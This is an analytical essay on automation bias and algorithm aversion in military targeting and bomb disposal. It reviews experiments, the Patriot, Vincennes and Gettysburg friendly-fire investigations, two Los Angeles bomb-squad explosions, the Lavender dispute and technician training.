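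In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same research, carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. When the AI system supplied the information, participants were less inclined to approve a strike than when intelligence officers did. The difference was greatest when many civilians might be harmed, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. In their project plan, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the three researchers had left open whether people would defer to a machine more, because it seemed objective, or less, because they worried about its limits.

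This is important evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve anything a computer suggests, which Shereshevsky thinks legal and ethical scholars repeat too readily. It comes from a large sample of people with military experience, looking at something like real equipment. But the study compared a machine with a human officer, which limits the conclusion. If participants approved, to use invented figures, 90% of the strikes that officers recommended and 80% of those that the system recommended, they would have shown aversion to the machine while still approving most of its targets. Both the officers' and the system's recommendations might deserve more scrutiny than they got.

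It is also unclear whether the participants were making a mistake. An officer who does not know how often the system is wrong has some reason to hesitate before a strike that may kill many civilians, but may know from experience how far to trust an intelligence officer. If the participants did make a mistake, it may have been trusting the human too much.

The setting also limits these experiments, because a participant judges only a few cases, knows that researchers are watching and has no commander waiting for the next target. A commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether people behave as usual under such scrutiny. The experiments also leave out the organisation's influence. Georgia Tech (2026) argues in passing, when discussing the Israeli targeting system Lavender, that lax rules of engagement probably contributed more to civilian deaths than automation bias did. Shereshevsky calls the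 work a single study with clear limitations.

### Trainee officers who ignored the labels

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* reports a 2024 experiment by an Australian team that used video clips instead of written scenarios. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers play the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon. Each trainee watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached a friendly soldier or walked past one. The trainee could move a crosshair and click to shoot, but the rules of engagement allowed shooting only after "a positive identification of hostile intent".

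In some clips the stranger had a rifle or other gun, and in others a camera or a phone. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of Athena AI, a commercial program that recognises objects in video. The trainees knew the labels could be wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on what they saw themselves, but the results imply that their own judgement was often wrong in one set of clips. The article gives model estimates instead of percentages. If the model is an ordinary logit, which converts such estimates into probabilities, trainees watching the sharper footage decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle but only about 29% of the time when it was a camera, meaning that most of them shot someone holding a camera. In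 the other set, with a gun or a phone, they were right about 95% of the time, so a label could have improved their decisions only slightly.

Correct labels therefore had many chances to prevent a mistake in the camera clips, and there is no sign that they did. Perhaps trainees ignored the labels because they had read that some were false. Or they may have recognised the camera and shot anyway because something about the person's approach looked hostile, in which case a label naming the object would have been irrelevant. The labels had no detectable effect, but the study is too small to establish that they had none. Even in the sharper camera clips, the margin of error is wide enough to hide an effect of eight or nine percentage points.

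### People who followed the robot

Experiments with physical robots have produced striking examples of people trusting a machine too much. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had volunteers follow a guide robot to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot made mistakes on the way. While the volunteers were in the room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and an alarm went off. The robot, now outside the door, pointed towards an exit the volunteers had never used. They could also have left the way they had come in.

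All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. Some went where it pointed, and others waited.

Holbrook and colleagues tested a decision closer to a military one in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a rapid series of pictures, each with a symbol marking an enemy or a civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it was an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave a randomly generated opinion, and the participant could reconsider. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their final decisions were substantially less accurate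 than their initial ones. An online experiment with virtual robots produced the same result.

The robot's physical presence probably doesn't explain why these results differ from those of the military surveys. People may find it harder to contradict something that stands in front of them and talks, but in Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment, whether participants faced a physical, human-like robot or saw it on a screen made no difference to how far they trusted it. In the online experiment, participants trusted the most human-like robot only modestly more than the least human-like one.

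### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in what people could check for themselves and in what the researchers compared.

| Experiment | What people could check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | A briefly shown aircraft, against three known features | Cadets gave in to wrong AI advice about 8% of the time, civilians about 18% |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Information about a proposed strike | Less approval for AI recommendations than for human ones, until people got more detail |
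| Dobos and colleagues | Video of the person they might shoot | Labels made no detectable difference |
| Robinette and colleagues | The way they had come in, now full of smoke | Everyone followed the robot |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Their memory of a symbol | Most reversed their decision when the robot disagreed |

Access to independent evidence explains much of the difference between these results. The Australian trainees could watch a person's hands for several seconds. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory they could not refresh, so a confident second opinion was the best new information they had. If this is the main reason, bomb technicians would be more likely to reject a wrong label on a clear photograph of a shell than a wrong reading of a cloudy X-ray.

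Rusty and muddy shells are hard for both people and programs to judge. If people deferred to the program most on these shells, they would be relying on it most where it was least accurate, which is the opposite of calibrated trust.

The conflicting results may depend more on which choice seems safe than on how high the stakes are. An officer who doubts an AI system can decline to approve the strike, which feels cautious. People in a smoky hallway have to go somewhere, so ignoring the robot feels risky too. High stakes do not explain the conflict. Shereshevsky points to research suggesting that people are reluctant to rely on machines in high-risk settings, and the Israeli results fit that, but Holbrook's participants gave in to the machine's advice even though they were also deciding whether to kill someone, in a simulation.

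Bomb disposal has a similar asymmetry. A technician who doubts a program's "safe" label can treat the shell as live, which usually just takes more time, but doubting a "live" label feels risky. A researcher who measured how often technicians overruled the program, without separating the two cases, could report aversion to its advice when the technicians were just being careful about "safe" labels.

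Feedback could also make people more or less likely to follow advice. Participants in the aircraft test learned how good they were in practice but not how good their adviser was, so they had to rely on its description. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Seeing a machine make mistakes can make people more careful, but it can also lead them to reject the machine altogether. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had seen a forecasting algorithm err avoided it even when it outperformed a human forecaster. Yet the volunteers in the smoke followed their robot even though they had seen it fail. They had only a moment to decide, and may have assumed that a machine built for emergencies had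 information they lacked.

Finally, the researchers used the same terms for different measurements. Holbrook's team and Kahn's counted how often people changed their minds, while the Israeli experiments compared approval of a machine's recommendations with approval of a person's. A technician who trusted a program less than a teammate, but more than was warranted, could easily show automation bias by the first measure and aversion by the second.

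None of these experiments used bomb technicians, but one that did would not be hard to design. Researchers could measure how accurately a program labels clean and muddy shells, then show fifty technicians the same hundred photographs, half of clean shells and half of muddy ones. Each technician would give an answer before and after seeing the program's label. Some photographs should contain a second shell that the program had missed, to test for errors of omission as well.

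### Remedies that researchers have tested

Explanations are the most popular remedy, and the Israeli results are the best military evidence for them. According to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, adding "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. A reader commenting on Schneier's post said the strike scenarios in the second experiment included three pieces of source data. Source data is more useful than a confidence score alone because an officer can judge whether it supports the choice of target.

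However, closing the gap between a machine and a human officer is an improvement only if the machine's recommendations are sound. An explanation that made people approve every recommendation more readily would also close the gap. To show that explanations improve judgement, researchers would have to find that explanations raise approval of good recommendations and lower approval of bad ones.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that designs best reduce automation bias when they get people to think critically about an answer and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. If a program outlines the part of an X-ray it identifies as a detonator, a technician can examine that area and disagree, whereas a fluent paragraph about why the object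 resembles a detonator gives the technician much less to check.

Another way to reduce over-reliance is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several designs for this in a task about choosing healthier ingredients. In one, people had to make their own decision before the AI's suggestion appeared. In others, they had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. However, people least liked the designs that reduced it most, which is a practical problem if technicians can switch the feature off.

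This supports the suggestion that a bomb technician should write down an identification before seeing the program's label. That can't be enough on its own, because participants in both the aircraft test and Holbrook's experiments answered first, and many of Holbrook's still gave up their answers. An early answer protects a technician only if they have some evidence for it and can go back to that evidence when the program disagrees. A technician with a robot at the device can often do so by moving the camera or taking another X-ray from a different angle.

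Warnings are easy to give, but the Australian study shows their weakness. Dobos and colleagues think that telling trainees about false labels may have led some to ignore all the labels, including the correct ones. A general warning that "the AI can make mistakes" doesn't help people decide when to trust it more. The cadets' response to the descriptions of testing suggests that people can use more specific information. Separate accuracy figures for clean and muddy shells would help a technician more, provided that somebody has measured both honestly.

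Holding people accountable can also help. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants in a simulated flight task that they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. The benefit depended on what people were accountable for, so an organisation that holds its technicians accountable only for speed should not expect the same result.

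Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Bomb-disposal technicians could not adjust a program's verdict on a shell in the same way, because the shell is either live or not. The nearest equivalent might be to let them make the program more cautious, so that it marks more objects as possibly live, but never less cautious than its tested setting.

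## Accident investigations and reports from combat

Accident investigators can study trained people making a real decision with an enemy nearby and a commander listening, which experimenters cannot do. But they start from a single event that they already know went wrong. Crews and technicians made fatal mistakes with highly automated air-defence systems, but bomb technicians in Los Angeles also made fatal mistakes without any autonomous machine.

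### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system whose radar tracks aircraft and missiles and guides interceptors towards them. Its software classifies each object it tracks, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The system can fire without an operator's approval in automatic mode but needs it in semi-automatic mode. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three airmen.

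The first was a British Tornado. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, it was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when a Patriot battery wrongly identified it as an anti-radiation missile. Such missiles home in on radar, so the Patriot crew believed their own battery was the target. Patriot units had no general air-defence role in that war, but they could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence.

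Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have prevented this. In this system, a ground unit sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft returns the correct reply. The Tornado's IFF had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure in the equipment, which seemed to the aircraft's crew to be working. The Patriot crew's main way of checking the software's label therefore also produced the wrong result.

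The battery's crew had few other people to ask. According to FlightGlobal, the battery was in "autonomous mode" because of the state of its communications equipment. In air defence, this term means that a unit is working without a link to its headquarters, not that the computer is in charge. A newspaper report reprinted by the AI Incident Database adds that the crew was inexperienced and refers to a "split-second decision", which is a journalist's phrase and not a measured time.

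US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the IFF failure, but Caplin (2004), a defence minister, told Parliament that it had also found faults in the rules: the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too wide, and the rules of engagement did too little to protect friendly aircraft. Both findings can be true, because a crew can faithfully follow bad rules. In that case, the people who wrote the rules made much of the decision.

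The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died on 2 April. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains how a new safeguard contributed to his death. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any missile was fired, so they had units put their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode.

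On 2 April, the system reported a false ballistic missile track, which Hawley attributes to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". Hawley says that the director only wanted to prepare. Under the standby rule, the launchers could not fire until a person gave this order, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor began to search for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead.

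Central Command's summary suggests instead that the headquarters meant to fire. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries reported an incoming missile, and the staff "had to quickly launch" something to stop it. If the staff did mean to fire, the confusion over the launchers matters less and the false track matters more. The two reports must also have seemed to confirm each other, but if the same interference had affected both radars, the second added almost no evidence.

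### What the Patriot investigators blamed

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Air-defence units also shared much less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Board also found that the way the Army operated Patriot did not suit the war. Operation was largely automatic and operators learned to trust the software, which would have made sense under heavy missile attack. But Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

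A system can be very accurate and still dangerous when enemy targets are rare. Two friendly aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or one for every 20,500. But Hawley counts only eleven engagements in all, and two of them, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. A classifier that looks for rare live shells among harmless ones has the same problem with false alarms.

The same review called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It judged that eight of the nine engagements of Iraqi missiles had succeeded and that the ninth probably had, and none of the missiles did any damage. Distrusting the system could also have been dangerous. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often no time to get approval when a ballistic missile is coming. No more came, so the effect of the restriction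 on missile defence is unknown.

Hawley traces the trouble to the designers' decision to adapt Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hardly anything else flies there, and in a nuclear war people would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Its software was "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and the automatic mode gave operators few opportunities to influence it.

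According to Hawley, the Army became overconfident after using Patriot against Iraqi missiles in 1991. It then cut the training and experience of the crews, who practised set drills more than problem-solving. Hawley concludes that an automated system operated by a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. But he is no longer sure what adequate training would be, because people are so bad at monitoring a machine that rarely requires them to act. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Bainbridge had made much the same point about industrial plants twenty years earlier.

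Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that it had "predicted everything". He is therefore well informed but not neutral, and what he predicted was the general kind of failure. Warnings that come true also get more attention afterwards than those that don't. His case is stronger because the Defense Science Board also criticised the automatic operation and the training, and because he reports that similar incidents still happened in later tests when events did not follow the script.

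The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because, in its view, there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight. The crews had done what the Army had trained them to do, and the board already knew that the missile was not real. A Central Command spokeswoman later said that no disciplinary action was warranted, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004).

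### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) is unusually informative because the investigators could compare what people remembered with what their consoles had shown. The ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded its radar data and many of the operators' button presses on tape.

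The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military and civilian aircraft, and headed towards the ship. The ship's Aegis system detected it 47 nautical miles away. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as local orders required for aircraft coming from Iran. The radar operators could not tell its size. The identification supervisor rightly checked the timetable of commercial flights, but the airliner had left 27 minutes late.

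The supervisor then misidentified the airliner. Any aircraft can answer an IFF query in what the Navy calls Mode III, but the crew took a Mode II reply as a sign of a military aircraft. Aegis recorded only Mode III replies from the airliner. However, the supervisor saw a Mode II code on a separate display, and intelligence reports had linked that code to Iranian F-14 fighters.

The separate display received replies from one area at a time, and the operator had to move that area by hand. The supervisor had placed the area over the airliner as the plane left Bandar Abbas, then did not move it for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but the display was still receiving replies from near the airfield. The investigators thought it had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, with atmospheric conditions carrying the signal unusually far. The supervisor announced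 a possible F-14, and another operator added "F-14" to the track on the large shared screen.

From then on, the crew's account and the recorded data moved apart.

| | What the ship reported after the shootdown | What Aegis recorded at launch |
|---|---|---|
| IFF replies | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 | Mode III, code 6760, throughout the flight |
| Altitude | 7,800 feet and descending | 12,950 feet and climbing |
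| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |

In the last half-minute before the captain fired, the sailor who coordinated tactical information told the others over an internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, although the sailor's own console would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the same data on a console but passed on the report without looking at the data. The officer later testified, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", explaining that those people had been reliable before.

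Captain Will Rogers was busy with the gunboats and trusted this adviser. The large screen in front of Rogers could not show altitude. One officer jumped up and said that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it, but nobody followed up on the warning.

A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that once people were sure they were facing an F-14, they unconsciously distorted new information to fit. The investigators also considered a simpler possibility, that the sailor had read out ranges which others took for altitudes, or had mixed up the two numbers. They couldn't settle the question, but they did trace one memory of 7,800 feet to the airliner's fall towards the sea, when it passed through that altitude about 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

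The ship tracked the flight for about seven minutes before firing. Rogers knew of it as a possible threat for three minutes and 40 seconds, but General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers had announced that he would fire at 20 miles, then waited until the aircraft was about ten miles away. The time pressure did not come from Aegis, which would not launch until an operator had pressed the right sequence of buttons. The operator got the sequence wrong several times.

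The investigators attributed the mistakes to stress, lack of time and the gun battle, and found no negligence by anyone in the US Navy. They held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly towards the fighting. The crew had taken the aircraft's silence as evidence that it was hostile, but the investigators thought the pilots had probably been too busy talking to air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency. Most of the technical recommendations were modest. The investigators suggested that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screen and making the IFF display follow the selected aircraft. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also promised psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crist had censured one person, but Carlucci ordered him to withdraw the censure, according to a memo in another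 copy of the U.S. Department of Defense file.

The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about which mistake mattered. Crist thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought neither the F-14 label nor the reported altitude had been critical, because without them Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that was closing fast and not answering. The investigators wrote that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information.

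Crowe had some reason to play down the errors, because he had repeated several of them in public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he first said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its normal corridor. It was actually climbing at a lower speed, inside the corridor. If nobody had kept the tapes, the crew's version might have become the official one.

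### Did Aegis recognise the airliner?

In their policy brief on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis "worked correctly" and identified the aircraft as civilian. In the paper on West Point cadets, they go further and describe the shootdown as algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected the system's correct answer. If this were right, the Vincennes would be the best-known example of people dying because operators did not trust a machine.

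In his review of the inquiry into the USS Vincennes's shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Admiral William Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised the ship's Aegis system as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this was "still a matter for human judgment". Aegis correctly measured the aircraft's position, altitude and speed, and detected the code it was sending. These facts fitted an airliner but did not rule out a fighter, since a military aircraft can also send a Mode III code and fly in a civilian corridor. No message on the ship identified the aircraft as an airliner, and a member of the crew had labelled it "F-14" on the shared screen.

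The crew went wrong mostly by trusting each other's spoken reports without checking them against good data. The participants in the Israeli experiments, who also trusted officers more than software, may have run a similar risk. The crew's first mistake came from reading too much into a signal on a display, but the case isn't straightforward automation bias. It isn't algorithm aversion as researchers define it either, because the crew had no correct recommendation to reject.

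Crowe recommended putting altitude where the captain could see it and requiring someone to confirm any report that might lead to a launch. These changes made sense because the crew had overlooked an altitude reading. If they had instead rejected a correct identification, the Navy should have taught them to trust Aegis more.

### USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea

Another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. Both crew members ejected and survived. Gettysburg also fired at a second F/A-18 and narrowly missed. This is among the best-documented recent friendly-fire cases because the Navy published its investigation a year later.

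TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the situation in the ship's combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights. American aircraft had just attacked the Houthis in Yemen, who responded earlier than expected with drones and anti-ship missiles. The crew therefore had to look for real missiles while their own aircraft were returning to the carrier. Many factors, some of them systemic, contributed to the mistaken shootdown.

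The investigators judged the captain more harshly than their predecessors had judged Rogers, concluding that his decision to fire was wrong given the information available to him at the time. They also blamed the wider organisation, because the cruiser had had too few chances to train with the rest of the carrier's group and people in the room had not backed up the captain forcefully enough. On the Vincennes, too, someone had raised the right possibility and then let it drop.

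After 36 years of improvements in computers, a crew with a similar system still mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy. The improvements may have prevented other mistakes that do not appear in accident reports. In both cases, the crew was fighting one threat when it misjudged something else. A bomb technician at a control point can usually avoid that situation by dealing with one device at a time.

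### Two explosions in Los Angeles

Bomb technicians have also made fatal or near-fatal errors without any advice from software. On 30 June 2021, the Los Angeles Police Department's bomb squad was handling about 32,000 pounds of illegal fireworks at a house in South Los Angeles. The technicians considered some of the homemade devices too unstable to drive across the city, so they decided to destroy them in the street inside a total containment vessel, a thick steel chamber mounted on a truck and designed to hold in an explosion.

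The vessel burst, injured 17 people, ten of them law-enforcement officers, and displaced dozens of residents. Police chief Michel Moore said the following month that the technicians had estimated the amount of explosive by eye instead of weighing it. They thought they had loaded about 16.5 pounds. Federal investigators put the figure at more than 42 pounds, well above what the vessel could safely contain.

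The technicians were not under attack and, unlike Rogers, did not have to decide within a minute. The department's inspector general later reported that a member of the squad had warned that the load was too big, and that colleagues had not acted on the warning. A team is supposed to catch one person's mistake, and this one could have done so, because the warning was correct.

With a scale, a far simpler tool than a robot, the squad could have closely estimated how much explosive it was loading. The weight would have included the devices' casings, so it would have given an upper limit rather than the exact amount. If that limit was over the vessel's rating, the squad could have split the load. Relying on an expert's eye when the squad could have weighed the devices was as much a mistake as the estimate itself.

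The second explosion killed three detectives from the arson and explosives unit of the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department on 18 July 2025, at a training centre in East Los Angeles. The day before, they had collected two hand grenades from an apartment building in Santa Monica. Sheriff Robert Luna said a week after the deaths that the grenades had been X-rayed and that the detectives had believed they were inert. One grenade exploded, and investigators could not find the other.

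Luna's statement is an early account, not the finding of a technical inquiry, and Crowe's first account of Iran Air 655 shows how wrong early accounts can be. The statement leaves open whether the X-ray picture was unclear, whether somebody misread a clear one, or whether the picture could have shown the difference. A grenade's fuze might look disarmed while its body still held explosive. Each possibility has a different remedy. Better software might help someone who had misread a picture, but it couldn't find a detail the X-ray had not captured.

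If Luna's account is right, the detectives judged a live item to be safe, which is the most dangerous kind of identification error. The US Air Force's rule that a team must assume the worst about anything it cannot identify might not have saved them, because it applies only when technicians know they are unsure, and these detectives seem to have been confident. A stricter rule would treat every grenade as live until someone had destroyed it from a distance, whatever the X-ray showed. This would use time and explosives on many harmless souvenirs, but safety would not depend on a technician correctly judging a grenade to be harmless.

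Both cases count against an argument sometimes made for keeping people in charge, that experienced technicians can be relied on to notice when something is wrong. The technicians were qualified specialists, and no autonomous machine misled them. However, neither case shows that a machine would have done better.

### The dispute over Lavender

The most serious allegations about people approving a machine's output concern Lavender, an Israeli military system used during the war in Gaza. No public inquiry comparable to the Vincennes investigation has settled them, so the evidence is mostly journalism and official denials.

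In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 published the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that Lavender, an AI system, rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, and that the army treated the system's lists almost as orders early in the war. By their account, officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

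The Israeli army denied this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 article by the Washington Post's Elizabeth Dwoskin, conclude that the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide was "likely incorrect". In their view, the way the army used Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before a strike. They discuss this in a footnote and say the controversy is beyond the scope of their paper, so the footnote should not count as an independent investigation.

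An officer who spends 20 seconds on a target may be deferring to a machine, or may be following a commander's instruction that no more time is needed. Only the first is automation bias. If the officer is following an instruction, someone decided in advance to accept the errors, and training officers to be more sceptical would change little unless the instruction changed too.

The alleged check would have caught very few errors, however attentive the officers were and however long they took. Suppose a list has 100 names and 10 of them are wrong. Confirming that each target is a man would catch none of the errors if all 10 were men, and only one if one of them were a woman. Catching the others would require separate evidence of what each person had done, such as an intelligence source that the software had not already used.

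Shereshevsky, who found no automation bias in his own experiments, argues that finding targets faster would be a problem even if every target were lawful. He imagines a human-led process that finds 100 targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. Armies have usually held back partly because they couldn't find or attack everything the law allowed, and faster software removes that limit. Checks also get shorter at this pace, because checking 50 targets a day takes 25 hours of work at half an hour each but less than 17 minutes at 20 seconds each. An army that wanted proper checks would have to hire more people or accept fewer targets.

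Kahn and colleagues report that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, and that information which once took hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes. Before that war, an American unit using the system had matched with 20 people the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. These figures measure speed and staffing, not how many of the targets were correct. To establish that, an inquiry would have to review a sample of strikes, including those that drew no complaints.

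Shereshevsky also leaves open whether the destruction would have been much less without such systems. An army determined to attack widely might have had human analysts find as many targets as they could. To attribute deaths to Lavender, an investigator would need to know what the same commanders would have done without it under the same rules.

### Hindsight and the cases that nobody investigates

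Anyone who reads about the Vincennes already knows that the aircraft was an airliner, so they notice the officer who suggested a commercial flight more than the intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend. Rogers heard both without knowing which would matter. He also knew that an Iraqi aircraft had hit USS Stark the year before and killed 37 sailors. The Stark's captain had not fired on the approaching aircraft. If Rogers had held his fire and the contact had been an F-14 on an attack run, investigators might have criticised him for ignoring the F-14 report.

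Investigators could reduce this effect by giving several experienced officers the information that Rogers had, minute by minute, without telling them how it ended. Some of the officers should receive cases in which the aircraft really was hostile. If most of them chose to fire at the airliner, the fault would lie more in the information and the rules than in one captain. This would be a fairer test than asking a board that knows the outcome whether the decision was reasonable, although the officers would not be deciding amid gunfire.

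Selection is a bigger problem, because armed forces investigate disasters but seldom decisions that went well. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of people's role in automated air defence, examines Iran Air 655, two later airliner shootdowns and the Patriot cases, all of which were failures. These cases can show how human control breaks down, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

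Accident reports can mislead because they leave out the mistakes that were caught. Suppose that a system wrongly labels friendly aircraft as hostile 1,000 times, and that crews catch the mistake 990 times. Investigators write reports on the ten failures. Someone who read all ten would think that human checks never worked, although they had worked 99% of the time. Reports would similarly understate the value of software if it prevented 990 human mistakes and nobody recorded them.

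USS Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and followed the same airliner. Two of its operators thought it was an Iranian civilian flight, and its captain decided it was no threat. This suggests that a crew could read the situation correctly with the data available that morning. But the Sides was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for it, so its captain had an easier decision. The investigators also collected an analysis of ships' warnings to aircraft over the previous month. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week were crossing the area, which gives some idea of how many encounters ended safely.

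Misidentification is also common when people decide without relying on an automated system. In 1994, American F-15 pilots looked at two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. GAO (1997), the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the military's investigations. At a training range in Kuwait, a Navy pilot mistook an observation post for the target and killed six people with three bombs, according to DVIDS's *Pilot Error Caused Bombing Deaths at Kuwaiti Range*. The day after the Tornado was lost, an American A-10 fired on US Marines in Iraq. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) attributes the attack to poor communications and a changed battle plan, and clears the pilots.

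Comparing these deaths with those caused by Patriot does not show which method is safer unless we also know how many decisions of each kind were made and how hard they were. Patriot's crews were looking for missiles that arrive within minutes, while the F-15 pilots could fly past their target to look at it.

Bomb squads can collect such numbers more easily than a ship's crew in a war. The organisation that cleared devices in Iraq with armoured excavators recorded its uneventful clearances as well as its accidents. Police bomb technicians could similarly record their estimate of each load's weight before weighing it, and after a few dozen loads they would know how far off they tend to be. Nobody outside the Los Angeles squad can say whether its estimate in June 2021 was a rare lapse or about as accurate as its other estimates.

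## How people are trained to use the robots

The bomb technicians in Los Angeles and the Patriot crews in Iraq were trained and still made serious mistakes. The argument that a robot is only as good as its operator therefore depends on what the training covers as well as how long it lasts. Driving the robot is probably the easiest part to teach. For the argument to hold, technicians must also be able to diagnose a device from a poor picture, decide when to leave the robot and work by hand, notice when a machine is wrong, and finish the job after it fails. American courses and rules cover diagnosis in detail but contain little on catching a machine's mistakes.

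### Becoming a bomb technician

The US Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps train their bomb technicians at the Naval School Explosive Ordnance Disposal at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, which they staff jointly, according to the Naval Education and Training Command. The services prepare their students differently. Air Force recruits first take a 26-day course in Texas that introduces the work and assesses whether they are likely to succeed. Army students spent seven weeks at Fort Lee, Virginia, before seven months in Florida, according to a 2021 U.S. Army article. Navy students learn to dive first. *EOD Diver Training*, a Navy document archived in 2016, lists nine weeks of dive school and 42 weeks at Eglin.

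For Air Force students, the main course lasts 143 academic days, or nearly 29 five-day weeks. *Schoolhouse Rock*, an October 2024 Air Force article by Nesukh, lists its eight divisions: demolition, core, tools and methods, ground ordnance, air ordnance, improvised devices, biological and chemical devices, and radiological and nuclear devices. Five of these cover kinds of weapon. Robots are one of several sets of tools, along with X-ray and mine-detection equipment.

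Early in their training, Army students at Fort Lee set up a robot's controller, drove the robot through an obstacle course and used it to retrieve a stuffed toy. They then had three days of robotics training in Florida, according to Staff Sergeant Daniel Dreibelbis, an instructor. There they used robots to scout improvised devices and place demolition charges, and they took a practical exam.

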